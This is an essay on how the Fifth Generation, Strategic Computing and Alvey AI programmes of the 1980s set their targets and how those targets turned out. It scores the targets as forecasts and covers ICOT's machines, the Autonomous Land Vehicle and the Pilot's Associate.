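# How government AI programmes of the 1980s misjudged progress, and what forecasters can learn

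## The three programmes and how a target can be scored as a forecast

In the early 1980s the governments of Japan, the United States and Britain each began a large research programme in advanced computing and artificial intelligence (AI). Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) paid for the Fifth Generation project, and a new Tokyo institute called ICOT carried it out. In the United States, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, ran Strategic Computing. Britain's Alvey Programme took its name from John Alvey, the British Telecom engineer who chaired the committee that proposed it.

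The Japanese and American planners published what their machines would be able to do, often in numbers, and by when. Research planners mostly avoid doing this. Some forty years later, anyone can check whether the targets were met, but scoring them as forecasts takes some care because expecting to hit a target is only one of several reasons people publish one.

### Expert systems and logic programming

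Two techniques made the plans look reasonable. The first, the expert system, is a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists and written out by hand. An invented example for cars that will not start might have two rules. If the starter motor is silent and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat. If the battery is flat and more than five years old, then it should be replaced. Using the driver's answers about the starter, the lights and the battery's age, the program infers from the first rule that the battery is flat, then uses that result in the second to recommend a new one. Separate, general-purpose software links the rules, so extending the system to fuel pumps only requires adding rules about fuel pumps. However, a person has to supply every rule, and the program cannot handle a case that no rule covers.

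By 1981 several such systems worked. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) describes two from Stanford. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and MYCIN diagnosed blood infections with about 600 rules drawn from long interviews with doctors. MYCIN matched specialists and clearly beat junior doctors. Industry had also started using such systems. Digital Equipment, an American computer maker, used one called R1 to work out which parts each customer's order needed. The paper credits R1 with $40 million of extra revenue over nearly four years, though most of that evidence arrived after the Japanese had drawn up their plan. The planners had a handful of successes to go on, each in a narrow field.

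Logic programming is a way of writing any program at all. The programmer states facts and rules, and the machine draws the inferences. In Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, a complete program can look like this:

```
parent(ann, ben).
parent(ben, cara).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines state that Ann is a parent of Ben, and Ben of Cara. The third states that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. When asked whose grandparent Ann is, the machine matches the question to the third line, finds Ann's child Ben, finds Ben's child Cara, and answers "Cara". The programmer did not specify the order of these lookups. In a 1983 lecture at ICOT, published as *Logic Programming*, the logician J. A. Robinson traced the idea to a long search for algorithms that capture deduction systematically.

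The notation attracted the Japanese because it seemed to do several jobs. In *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, Kowalski (1984) named AI, databases, software specification and parallel computing. In the toy program, the first two lines are a small database, and the third specifies what "grandparent" means and can also be run. If Ann had five children, five processors could search for her grandchildren at the same time, each looking for the children of one child.

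The planners also needed a unit for the speed of logical inference, since the usual units counted machine instructions or arithmetic operations. The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body backed by government and industry, had organised the committee that designed the project. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981) defined one LIPS, or logical inference per second, as one step of syllogism per second. The grandparent question takes about three such steps. The committee estimated that an ordinary computer used 100 to 1,000 instructions for each step, which put the machines of the day at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS, and it wanted at least a thousand times that speed.

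The committee's decision to invest in speed rested on its reading of the state of AI. It wrote that the understanding of ordinary language and the organisation of knowledge were coming within reach. It also conceded that research so far had covered only small vocabularies and narrow subjects, and that machine translation had already disappointed people once. It offered three explanations: researchers lost interest once they had solved a problem in principle, entering knowledge by hand took a great deal of labour, and computers built for arithmetic were too slow at inference. It judged the slow computers the most damaging. If that was right, a fast inference machine would make the other problems easier to solve. But the diagnosis was untested, since nobody had yet run a language program a thousand times faster to see whether it handled language any better.

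Chips, at least, were improving on schedule. In the mid-1980s, Gaines noted in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that the number of logic gates on a chip had doubled every year from 1959 to 1973 and about every eighteen months since. He also argued that manufacturers would soon make more chips than professional buyers could absorb, that only consumers could take up the surplus, and that consumers would want computers they could simply talk to.

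### From the Lighthill report to three programmes

Ten years earlier, in 1973, Britain's Science Research Council had published a survey of AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill, who found that the work had fallen far short of its promises. Gaines agrees that AI had been oversold, but adds that the survey was commissioned partly because people building up new computer science departments feared that AI groups elsewhere would take the money and the expensive machines. British AI research had little funding for the next decade. American funders had also become less enthusiastic, partly because of a sceptical official report on machine translation in 1966. According to Toosi and colleagues, DARPA began to require specific timelines and a clear account of deliverables in each proposal. This gave researchers who wanted its money a reason to set dates for their goals.

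From 19 to 22 October 1981, Japan presented its plan at an international conference in Tokyo. Gaines recalls it as a shock. The announcement came from an unexpected source, and it put AI at the centre of a national industrial plan when Western governments and companies still treated AI as a sideline. After Japan's successes in cars and semiconductors, people took its planning seriously.

Reactions at the conference were calmer. In JIPDEC's record (1982), the German panellist Norbert Szyperski called the name "fifth generation" a very good marketing idea. Schorr, from IBM's research division, called the project high-risk and expected some of it to fail. A speaker from Digital Equipment, which was already using expert systems internally, suspected that even partial success would be significant. All three had heard four days of technical detail, and none treated the targets as a settled schedule.

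Alarm about the Fifth Generation project grew outside Japan. *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982) already discussed reactions to the project as well as the project itself. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford pioneer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book whose subtitle referred to "Japan's Computer Challenge to the World". Feigenbaum had lectured at the Tokyo conference, and a race in AI was likely to benefit his own field. John McCarthy's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) reflected the mood, opening with the remark that Japan had replaced the Soviet Union as the world's second industrial power. Canada also sent a group to look at the project, and *Fifth Generation Computing 1984* (Aleliunas, Burkowski and colleagues, 1984) reported to the Canadian government on the two-week visit.

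New funding followed in Britain and the United States. The Alvey committee reported in 1982, and the next year the British government approved its programme, restoring support to a field it had funded little since the Lighthill report. American computer and chip companies formed a joint research venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing in 1983. The plan was aimed at military uses, and the Japanese project gave DARPA a convenient argument for funding it.

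| Programme | Main sponsor | Dates | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | MITI | 1982–1992 | ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) |
| Strategic Computing (US) | DARPA | 1983–1993 | about $1 billion |
| Alvey (Britain) | Department of Trade and Industry, Ministry of Defence, Science and Engineering Research Council | approved 1983, planned for five years | £350 million, of which £200 million from government |

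The Japanese figure comes from Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). Toosi and colleagues give more than $1.3 billion for Japan's ten-year plan, without a breakdown. Ishikawa's figure is more reliable because he wrote about this one project after its planned ten years had ended.

### Targets, promises and forecasts

A target is a level of performance that a programme said it would reach by a stated date. A promise is a statement that someone makes to win money or support. A forecast is what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability attached. One sentence can be all three, but a target is a forecast only if the people who set it thought they would probably hit it.

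How far a missed target reflects on a team's judgement depends on how likely the team thought it was to meet it. Suppose a team privately gives each of ten targets a 30 per cent chance, and it meets three. The team forecast well, although a newspaper would report seven failures. If it had privately given each target a 90 per cent chance, the same three successes would show that it had badly misjudged its field.

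JIPDEC's plan mixes all three kinds of statement. It reads as a forecast where it states that the project "expects to achieve its target in ten years". On the same page, the committee explains that the target must be ambitious "in order to stimulate originality in research", which is a reason to set it high whether or not anyone will reach it. A page later, the committee concedes that a rigid target suits long-term research badly, and it allows for amendments. The plan also promotes the project by saying it would give Japan bargaining power abroad and help with energy shortages and an ageing population.

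The selling had an immediate purpose, because the targets were announced to the world before the project had its money. At the Tokyo conference MITI's representative, Okamatsu, described the aim modestly, as exploring possibilities and developing concepts for future computers. He said the ministry had spent only ¥15 million on preparatory studies that year. It had asked for about ¥500 million for the project's first year, had some ¥10 billion in mind for the first three, and was still arguing with the Ministry of Finance "day after day".

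Published plans blur the categories because they have to persuade a finance ministry, tell engineers what to build and impress foreign competitors, all in the same document. A planner who writes "we give this one chance in three" helps the engineers but gives the finance ministry an excuse to refuse funding. JIPDEC's committee attached no probabilities to its targets, so nobody can now tell exactly how confident its members were. But the plan was detailed and set intermediate goals for most of the applications, which suggests that they thought the targets were reachable. That is enough to treat the targets as rough forecasts, though a miss may reflect a deliberately ambitious target as well as bad judgement.

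### Scoring

Each target has one of four outcomes. The programme may have met it by the deadline. Someone may have met it later, in which case the score includes the date, because being three years late is a different mistake from being thirty years late. Someone may have built machines with the stated capability using a method the planners had not backed. Such a target is usually met late too, so it also gets a date, but a score that recorded only the delay would omit that the planners may have been right that the capability was possible and wrong about how to achieve it. Finally, the target may be too vague to score.

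JIPDEC's plan contains both targets that can be scored and targets that cannot. It said that the intelligence of the new systems would improve until it approached that of a human being. No test could settle that, so it gets no score. The plan also called for a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would get 90 per cent of the work right, leave the rest to human editors and cost at most 30 per cent of what human translators charged. This target can be scored, but only with some interpretation, because the plan did not define what the 90 per cent was a percentage of. A system that gets nine words in ten right is far worse than one that gets nine sentences in ten right.

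The same plan schedules finished prototypes for 1990 but elsewhere gives a period of ten years, and the project, which started in April 1982, was due to end in 1992. When a plan gives more than one date, the later one counts, so that a target is scored as missed only if it missed every date. Only the original wording of a target counts, because hardly any programme would ever fail if planners could lower a target halfway through and then claim to have met it.

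People remember these programmes partly because they disappointed, so they are far from a random sample of ambitious state projects, and no scoring rule can correct for that. *Introduction to the fifth generation* mentions that MITI also had national projects in supercomputing and robotics at the time. Gaines describes the supercomputing project as an eight-year effort that began in January 1982, with six computer companies and a target of 10 billion arithmetic operations a second. That target had a number and a date as clear as any in the Fifth Generation plan, and Gaines complains that the press lumped the two projects together even then. Today the supercomputing project rarely comes up in discussions of failed technology forecasts. Counting misses among the famous programmes will therefore tend to overstate how often ambitious state programmes miss their targets, and we can't tell by how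 much from the famous programmes alone.

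## The Fifth Generation project: what was projected and what was built

JIPDEC's committee divided the project into 26 research themes, from chip design to machine translation, and for most of them it specified what the finished system should be able to do. Five themes were applications, which the committee called "basic" because it expected all kinds of products to need the same abilities in the 1990s. Most of the five had an interim target for the project's middle years and a final one for its end. The table gives the main targets, along with the planned knowledge base (a store of rules and facts for the machine to reason with) and the speed of the inference machine.

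| System | Interim target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 5,000 words, as an aid to translators | 100,000 words, several languages, 90 per cent accuracy, at most 30 per cent of the human cost |
| Question answering | 2,000 words and 1,000 rules, in limited specialist fields | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules, in a variety of professional fields |
| Speech typewriter | Simple sentences, hundreds to thousands of words | About 10,000 words, with analysis of meaning and correction of errors |
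| Spoken conversation | Several thousand words | About 10,000 words, natural conversation |
| Speaker identification | 50 to 60 people | Several hundred people |
| Stored images | About 10,000 | About 100,000, each found in a tenth of a second on average |
| Go | Amateur 10 kyu | Amateur 1 dan |
| Knowledge base | 2,000 rules, 1 million data items | 20,000 rules, 100 million data items |
| Inference speed | None given | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS |

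Go grades count down through the kyu levels to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan, so the committee was asking for an improvement of ten grades in the second half of the project. An amateur 1 dan is a good club player.

The interim targets were easier than their word counts suggest. The interim question-answering system could rely on its user for extra information when a question was ambiguous, and the interim typewriter only had to take down simple sentences. The final targets required understanding. The finished conversation system had to understand people's questions, and the finished typewriter had to analyse meaning as it took dictation. This matters a great deal in Japanese, where many words sound alike and a typist can only tell from the meaning which characters to use. The committee therefore left most of the hard part of language to the last three years. A team could have met every interim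 language target without learning much about its chances of meeting the final ones.

The order of work made this worse. The committee blamed slow computers for most of AI's difficulties, so it expected the new machine to help the applications. But the schedule had engineers building the final hardware in the last three years, the same period in which the full-size translation and question-answering systems were to run on it. If the machine worked but language turned out to be hard for some other reason, there would be hardly any time left to discover that, and even less to fix it.

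### Ten years at ICOT

Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, relayed an account by Koichi Furukawa, a former member of the committee's task group. The work followed the planned stages fairly closely, with three years on basic technology, four on subsystems and three on a complete prototype. Halfway through the last stage, the planners added an eleventh year for evaluation and improvements. The first stage cost about ¥8 billion, a little less than the ¥10 billion MITI had had in mind. The second cost about ¥22 billion, the third about ¥21 billion, and the extra year about ¥3.6 billion. The total of roughly ¥54 billion agrees with Ishikawa's figure. According to Michard (1992), ICOT grew over the decade from about 40 researchers to about 200, including some foreign visitors.

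ICOT began with Prolog. When several rules might apply to a question, Prolog tries one and, if that fails, goes back and tries the next. This is convenient for the programmer, but Prolog had no built-in way to describe processes that run side by side and exchange results. ICOT wanted a machine with a thousand processors, so this was a serious problem, as Furukawa says.

ICOT's researchers looked at experimental "committed choice" languages from abroad, in which each rule has a test. As soon as one rule passes its test, the machine commits to that rule and discards the alternatives, so no process has to undo work that another has already built on. Kazunori Ueda, one of the researchers, designed a simpler language of this type, GHC, and ICOT based its own language, KL1, on it.

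Furukawa regards GHC as the most important achievement of the project. But a program in a committed-choice language like GHC does not go back and look for other answers, so a programmer who wants all of Ann's grandchildren has to program the search. Part of the appeal of logic programming in 1981 was that the programmer stated the facts and the machine did the searching, which the project's central language no longer offered.

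With KL1 settled, ICOT could divide its work into building parallel hardware for the language and writing software in it. Several of the applications planned in 1981 did not fit this division well. Machine translation had been dropped by September 1987 at the latest. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, ICOT's director, Fuchi (1987), told a translation conference in Hakone that the project "does not directly include machine translation". He described it as a supplier of component technology to whoever would build such systems later. This was a large retreat from the 1981 plan, which gave accuracy and cost figures for a finished translation system. Fuchi knew that plan well, having chaired the committee's group on basic theory.

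Fuchi did not say when ICOT had made the change or exactly why, but his talk contains some clues. He argued that better translation would need very large electronic dictionaries and much other knowledge. Work on the dictionaries had started inside the Fifth Generation project and then moved to a separate institute as a sister project. He also mentioned that other groups were already building practical translation systems. ICOT seems to have come to see translation as largely a problem of gathering knowledge, and to have handed that problem to someone else, but this is a guess from one short paper.

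The same paper gives some idea of how far the language work had got after five years. Fuchi reported a test of two parsers (programs that work out a sentence's grammatical structure) on three English sentences. The older parser took 23 to 113 seconds per sentence and the newer one 0.8 to 1.8 seconds. He saw this as evidence that the approach had practical value, though some of the gain may have come from the different compilers he used.

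The test also covered only grammar. It found five possible structures for one sentence and six for another, and choosing between them requires some knowledge of what the writer meant. The committee had left that problem until the final stage. ICOT was working on it in an experimental system called DUALS, which was meant to follow connected discourse.

Other application targets disappeared less visibly. When Furukawa restated the committee's goals in 1993, he listed a set of hardware and software technologies and a prototype with a thousand processors running at 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, but left out translation, speech, images and Go. The German AI researcher Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, confirms that ICOT dropped some "less central topics". He adds that it had good reasons, but names neither the topics nor the reasons. Anyone who knew the project only from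 Furukawa's summary would conclude that its whole aim had always been a fast parallel computer and that it had almost completely succeeded.

### The machines of 1992

By 1992 ICOT had five models of its parallel inference machine (PIM). The largest had 512 processors and another had 256, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Bibel credits the project with reaching 100 million LIPS on programs in KL1. Warren's *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, a 1992 report for the same review, puts the speed at "100 megalips plus".

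Furukawa's figures make the claim of 100 million LIPS plausible. They imply about 200,000 LIPS for each processor board, or 102 million for 512 boards. That total assumes every processor is always busy, so 100 million LIPS is probably close to the machine's maximum speed. The top of the target range was ten times higher. Furukawa expected a machine the size of a large cabinet to reach that speed around 2000.

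By the same arithmetic, a single PIM processor was between two and twenty times as fast at inference as an ordinary computer of 1981, and the rest of the gain came from using 512 of them. Getting that gain was an achievement, since processors working on one problem can easily spend much of their time waiting for each other. Bibel reports that on a number of ICOT's programs, speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors.

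But ordinary computers had also improved. ICOT had built single-processor workstations called PSI for its own researchers, and Warren judged that advanced commercial processors now ran Prolog at least as fast. He thought commercial parallel computers might also come close to PIM if someone moved ICOT's software onto them. Stevens (1992), in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, flatly denied that special-purpose hardware gave knowledge-based systems a performance advantage.

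Bibel disagreed, expecting specialised machines to win eventually, but he conceded that general-purpose machines may improve enough during a specialised machine's development to cancel its advantage. The committee had set its target as an absolute speed, so none of this affects whether the project met it. If the committee had promised a machine ten times as fast at inference as anything on sale in 1992, the project would probably have missed the target.

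The software impressed the evaluators more than the hardware did. PIMOS, the operating system, had about 133,000 lines of KL1. Many computer scientists had thought logic programming unsuitable for operating systems, because an operating system has to keep track of things that change all the time, such as which program is using which piece of memory. ICOT also wrote a database system, a language for representing knowledge and a theorem prover. It tried the machines on computer-aided design, genetic data and legal reasoning.

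Most of this software needed ICOT's own machines. KL1 had a version for ordinary Unix computers, but it was too slow and limited for the large programs. MITI decided to give the software away, and a two-year follow-on project to make it run properly on Unix began in April 1993.

| Target | Score in 1992 | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | Met, at the bottom of the range | Bibel and Warren both report 100 million |
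| Prototype with 1,000 processors | Missed | 512 in the largest machine |
| Machine translation | Missed | Outside the project by 1987 |
| Question answering, speech, speaker identification, images, Go | Missed | No system of the required standard among the reported results |
| Knowledge base | Not scored | ICOT built a database system, but the evaluators give no capacity for it |

The translation score is certain, but the evidence for question answering, speech, images and Go is indirect. The evaluators did not mention a machine that could hold a natural conversation or play Go like a good club player, though they had every opportunity to and several were looking for things to praise. Warren complained that ICOT had put too much effort into hardware and operating systems, and too little into the knowledge-processing software and applications central to the original idea. Others later built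 systems with several of the missing abilities, mostly by other methods.

The table omits one application, a program for algebra, because its final target was too vague for anyone to tell when it had been met. The committee wanted the program first to match MACSYMA, an existing system, with some additions, and then to become more sophisticated.

The committee planned prototypes for 1990, and the evaluators reported the result in June 1992, so ICOT met the speed target only by the later of the plan's dates. The forecast was still remarkable, because in 1981 nobody had a parallel inference machine of any size, the planners had not yet chosen among six candidate designs, and the language that eventually ran on the machine did not exist. The planners were right, to within a factor of two, about the number of processors needed to reach the bottom of their range. They were much less accurate about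 what people would be able to do with the speed.

### Basic research or a commercial project?

On 5 June 1992 the New York Times ran a story, reproduced by Thayer Watkins, headlined "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". Executives in Japan replied that such programmes could be valuable even without useful products, and that this one had trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers.

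The foreign researchers who evaluated the project that month were more favourable, but most of them had close ties to it. Bibel had given an invited lecture at the 1981 conference and admits to sharing the project's vision. Stevens, from Argonne National Laboratory, had worked with ICOT on joint research. Tick (1992, *ICOT Evaluation Report*) had spent a year at ICOT on an American grant. Shapiro (1992) had designed one of the languages from which GHC descended. He wrote that the evaluation workshop seemed like "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials in the room. One logic programmer after another praised the project and asked for it to be extended, and Shapiro then did the same. The evaluators' criticisms therefore deserve more weight than their praise.

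Shapiro wrote that he and other believers had hoped that within ten years logic programming would have shown its superiority beyond doubt and commercial applications would be well on their way. Neither had happened. He thought ICOT's applications showed that the approach was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives. He attributed this partly to the schedule, which left little time for applications after the hardware and basic software were ready, and more to the artificial setting, in which nobody who needed the applications was developing them.

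Stevens concluded that ICOT's systems were not so much easier to use that people would switch from conventional ones at once. He thought it unlikely that the world would adopt such systems as a major alternative for non-numerical computing. *Report on FGCS Project*, another evaluation, raises the possibility that too little effort went into winning the real support of the Japanese manufacturers, even though they had lent staff and worked as subcontractors.

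Defenders of the project answered that these are the wrong tests. Bibel distinguishes several ways of judging it and rejects most of them. He calls counting how many of the 1981 report's targets were met "the accountant's way" and considers it rather meaningless for basic research on this scale. He also sees no sense in judging the project by its economic effects, because they take many more years to appear. At the time of writing he put them at "probably close to zero". He argues that the 1981 report included a vision of knowledge engineering for political reasons, and that the public was disappointed because people abroad had mistaken this vision for the final targets.

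The 1981 report partly supports this defence. JIPDEC's committee wanted original research and was tired of seeing Japan follow other countries. It wrote that the early discovery of a dead end was "no less important than a successful end", which people often say of research but rarely of product development. It also asked for publicity work to prevent misconceptions abroad. Some passages are vision, and nobody should score them as forecasts. For example, the committee saw signs that fifth generation computers might reorganise farming and fishing so well that Japan could feed itself.

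However, Bibel is wrong about the application targets. The committee listed numerical targets for translation, speech, images and Go in tables, marked many of them as interim or final, and scheduled them stage by stage alongside the hardware. Foreign journalists and the committee may both have exaggerated how likely the targets were to be met, but the journalists did not have to misread the plan to find them.

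The report also set out commercial aims. The committee expected fifth generation computers to be "in wide use" in the 1990s and wrote that they would "ultimately form the core computers" of that decade. It asked for a smooth transition from older machines, and for new ones flexible enough to run existing software. It also warned the project not to lose sight of economic feasibility. The requirement that machine translation cost no more than 30 per cent of human translation suggests that the purpose was not only to learn how translation works. Whatever MITI's reasons for combining scientific and industrial aims, both were in writing from the beginning.

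Stevens is closer to the truth in saying that people were confused about which kind of project it was. He also proposed a test that applies to either kind. He suggested that the project would have succeeded if it had solved one or more hard problems in AI or computer science, or if a company had committed to products based on the results. He then asked whether any of this had happened without anyone revealing it, which is a fairly damaging question from a friendly evaluator. Bibel would presumably have pointed to PIMOS, and to the demonstration that a whole computer system could be built on a single logical language. Stevens accepted that ICOT had shown this much.

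The committee had planned prototypes for the end of the project and wide use in the following decade. By those dates, it was a little early to judge the project commercially in June 1992, when there were no products, but the forecast of wide use later proved wrong. The project's follow-on work went into moving the software to other people's computers, and two of the five PIM models are now in the National Science Museum in Tokyo.

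The training of researchers is easier to defend, though it gets no score because it was not a capability target. Tick describes engineers from rival companies working together, using electronic mail and publishing abroad when Japanese corporate research rarely allowed any of this. ICOT produced unusually many PhDs for a Japanese research organisation, and several of its people became professors. Bibel adds that Western scientists had rarely taken Japanese computer research seriously before the project, but now treated their Japanese colleagues as equals. If that is right, the project achieved much of what the committee wanted for Japan's international standing.

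Basic research can miss its targets and still be worth the money, and Bibel may well be right that counting targets is a poor way to value ICOT's work. But this defence excuses the committee's forecasts less than its proponents hoped, because the committee published figures and dates, and most of the applications did not arrive on time. Yuji Yamadori, a director at JIPDEC, wrote in 1993 that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent". That slightly understates the project's success with the machine but greatly overstates its success with the applications.

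## Strategic Computing: what was projected and what was demonstrated

DARPA started with specific uses, whereas the Japanese planners designed a machine and expected many uses to follow from it. In *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan dated 28 October, DARPA chose three military systems and worked back to the software, computers and chips they would need. The Autonomous Land Vehicle would drive itself across country on reconnaissance. The Pilot's Associate would help fighter pilots who were receiving more information than they could handle. A battle management system would help the commander of an aircraft carrier group make decisions.

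### The plan of October 1983

DARPA expected these applications to "pull" the technology along. Each would need abilities such as vision, speech, language or expert reasoning. Those abilities would need faster computers, and the computers would need better chips.

The land vehicle is the clearest example. In a university experiment of the time, a robot moving down a corridor needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so it would have to compute about 15,000 times as fast. DARPA expected ordinary single-processor computers to get faster by at most 20 to 30 per cent a year, or at most about fourteenfold in ten years. The vehicle would therefore need computers with many processors working at once, and DARPA allowed it at most about 230 kilograms of computers, running on less than a kilowatt. Once the vision software and the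 computers existed, the armed forces could use them for other purposes, such as guiding cruise missiles.

The table gives the main estimates. A rule "fires" each time an expert system examines it and responds to it.

| Part of the system | Estimated need | State of the art in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Land vehicle: navigation | 6,500 rules, firing at 7,000 a second | About 2,000 rules, firing at 50 to 100 a second |
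| Land vehicle: vision | 10 to 100 billion instructions a second | 30 to 40 million |
| Pilot's Associate | Several thousand rules just to monitor the basic flight systems | Rules processed at perhaps a hundredth of the speed needed |
| Battle management | 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second, plus about 1 billion for language | No system that did the whole job |

DARPA wanted the land vehicle to travel up to 50 km between two points. It would plan a route from a digital map, change the route when its sensors found something unexpected, work out its position from landmarks, and identify targets when it arrived. The battle management system was meant to display the whole battle area, suggest what the enemy intended, propose responses, simulate the outcome of each, write up the commander's choice as an operation plan, and revise its own rules after each phase of the fighting.

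The land vehicle figures were very rough estimates scaled up from laboratory experiments. Elsewhere in the same plan, DARPA put the vehicle's long-range vision needs at a trillion operations a second, 10 to 100 times the estimate in the table. Apparently nobody knew how much computing vision would take. DARPA knew that a method might behave differently at full scale, and gave this as a reason for testing the technology in demanding applications. It also accepted that existing programs recognised objects only in very narrow settings, and that researchers would have to find more general techniques, a need that is much harder to quantify in a plan than a shortage of computing power.

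As well as the applications, DARPA set dated objectives for the abilities behind them. The years are American fiscal years, which end in September.

| Year | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognise simple terrain with crude objects | Understand some commands and queries |
| 1988 | Match landmarks to maps in simple terrain | Understand paragraph-length intelligence reports on air threats |
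| 1990 | Match landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | Hold a conversation about a planning task |
| 1992–93 | Carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment (1992) | Understand streams of text and support planning for several users (1993) |

DARPA set similar objectives for speech, with exact vocabulary sizes. For hardware, it wanted a signal-processing computer that could perform a billion operations a second by 1986 and a trillion by the end of the decade, as well as general-purpose machines with 1,000 processors.

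The Strategic Computing plan estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million, although the figure on a later page is $500 million. The budget was to rise from $50 million in 1984 to $150 million in 1986, and spending would peak around the end of the decade.

DARPA hedged some of its targets. It introduced the 50-kilometre vehicle with the word "imagine" and warned that it might later prefer an underwater vehicle. But it also wrote "we believe that the goals are achievable", which is close to a forecast.

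The vision schedule was a compromise, according to *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the programme. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager responsible for the land vehicle, and a colleague asked experienced vision researchers what would be reasonable. Kelly thought their answers far too conservative and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected strenuously. The two sides settled on a schedule that Kelly still considered too easy and the researchers still considered too hard. By the definition used earlier, the schedule was Kelly's forecast, but not that of the people who would have to do the work.

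### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Roland and Shiman's book is also the main source for what happened next. DARPA commissioned it but withdrew its support before the historians had finished, and they never got complete access to the agency's records. They made up for some of this with interviews and papers from former employees' attics and garages.

In August 1984 DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle, an eight-wheeled box about three metres high, and to test it near Denver. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. A video camera filmed the road, and the software found its edges and calculated a line of points down the middle. Another program plotted a course through these points, and a third steered the vehicle along it. In the first demonstration, the vehicle could drive without visual guidance for up to a quarter of the distance.

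| Date | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Paved, mostly straight road | 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds (about 3.5 km/h), with 870 metres under visual control |
| November 1985 | Straight road at up to 10 km/h, a sharp curve at 3 km/h, a T-junction and a return trip, all under visual control | Passed, with some erratic behaviour |
| Summer 1987 | Open country, with a route chosen by the vehicle's software | Steered round gullies, bushes, rocks and steep slopes |
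| November 1987 | Road with plastic rubbish bins as obstacles | Top speed 20 km/h, average 14 km/h, and up to 8 km/h around the bins |

Another demonstration, in June 1986, went well enough for Kelly to repeat it for the press. DARPA claimed that even the first run was 100 times as fast as any autonomous vehicle had driven before. The run across open country, which used software from the aircraft company Hughes, was the first in which an autonomous vehicle chose its own cross-country route using only a digital map and its sensors.

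The vehicle passed all its formal demonstrations but fell far short of the 1983 target. Its top speed was a third of what was planned, and it reached that speed on a road where it had already been tested many times. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, Martin Marietta's engineers ran more than 400 tests, including 60 over the whole track.

Vision was the main difficulty. The software's performance varied with the light and the position of the sun, from month to month and sometimes from one test to the next. It could tell tarmac from the dirt beside it, but failed when heavy vehicles had carried dirt onto the road. In autumn, the low sun glittered on pebbles in the road surface and confused the system. Shadows and patches of fresh asphalt also caused trouble.

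The engineers also found they needed different programs for different roads. Maryland's first road-following program worked in the laboratory, but on the track it sometimes calculated that the road folded back underneath itself. Its replacement assumed the ground was flat, which made it fast but inaccurate. A third program could handle hills but not curves. A fourth solved that problem but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

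More computing power would have helped with the fourth program, but much less with shadows and glittering pebbles, because in those cases the software had no reliable way to tell what was road. As late as 1991, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who had built their own test vehicle under the programme, reported that no single vision system could handle every kind of road. Their later vehicles drove much faster using neural networks, a technique that Strategic Computing had largely discounted.

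The order of work made things worse, as it had in Tokyo. DARPA started the applications at about the same time as the research meant to supply them, and it signed some of the research contracts after the vehicle's first demonstration. Martin Marietta therefore had to begin with equipment it could buy. It then had to prepare a demonstration every few months, with the press and Congress paying attention, and could not risk experimental software failing in public. University researchers who were supposed to test their programs on the vehicle could rarely get time on it.

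The project did eventually pull in some new technology. By the summer of 1987 the vehicle carried Warp, a parallel computer that Carnegie Mellon had developed with the programme's money, and software from the university was also arriving. But on 6 November, just after the successful demonstration, a review panel visited Denver. One of its members, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, called the project "too much demo-driven". He complained that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration.

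DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, but few of them used it. The army had shown little interest. One officer, who had misunderstood the vehicle's purpose, complained that its size, slow speed and white colour would make it an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending over $13 million on the first phase.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the land vehicle stifled technology instead of advancing it, and used money that might have done more good in basic research. Their conclusion seems right about the demonstrations, though a slower schedule alone would not have produced the missing vision methods.

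### The Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate did not need computer vision, because its information came from the aircraft's instruments and sensors and from the pilot. Its designers could therefore rely much more on expert systems. They planned five, for mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the tactical situation, tactics, and communication with the pilot. DARPA had named an appropriate final test in 1983, which was to compare pilots' combat performance with and without the system on instrumented flight ranges.

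Two industrial teams began work in 1986. DARPA gave $13.2 million to the team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to the one led by McDonnell Aircraft. The companies paid half the cost, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter.

In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its system in a cockpit simulation. According to the Good Science Project, an American group interested in how research is organised, the system found and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when the situation changed, advised on evasive action and released flares. It needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight. A real pilot would have needed the answers six times as fast, from a computer small enough for a cockpit. This shortfall did not put the project behind schedule, because Lockheed had not used the fastest available computers and the planners expected suitable parallel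 machines around 1990. McDonnell's system performed poorly.

A second successful demonstration followed in November 1989. By then Lockheed had rewritten some of the programs in faster languages, and the system could reason from less reliable sensor data.

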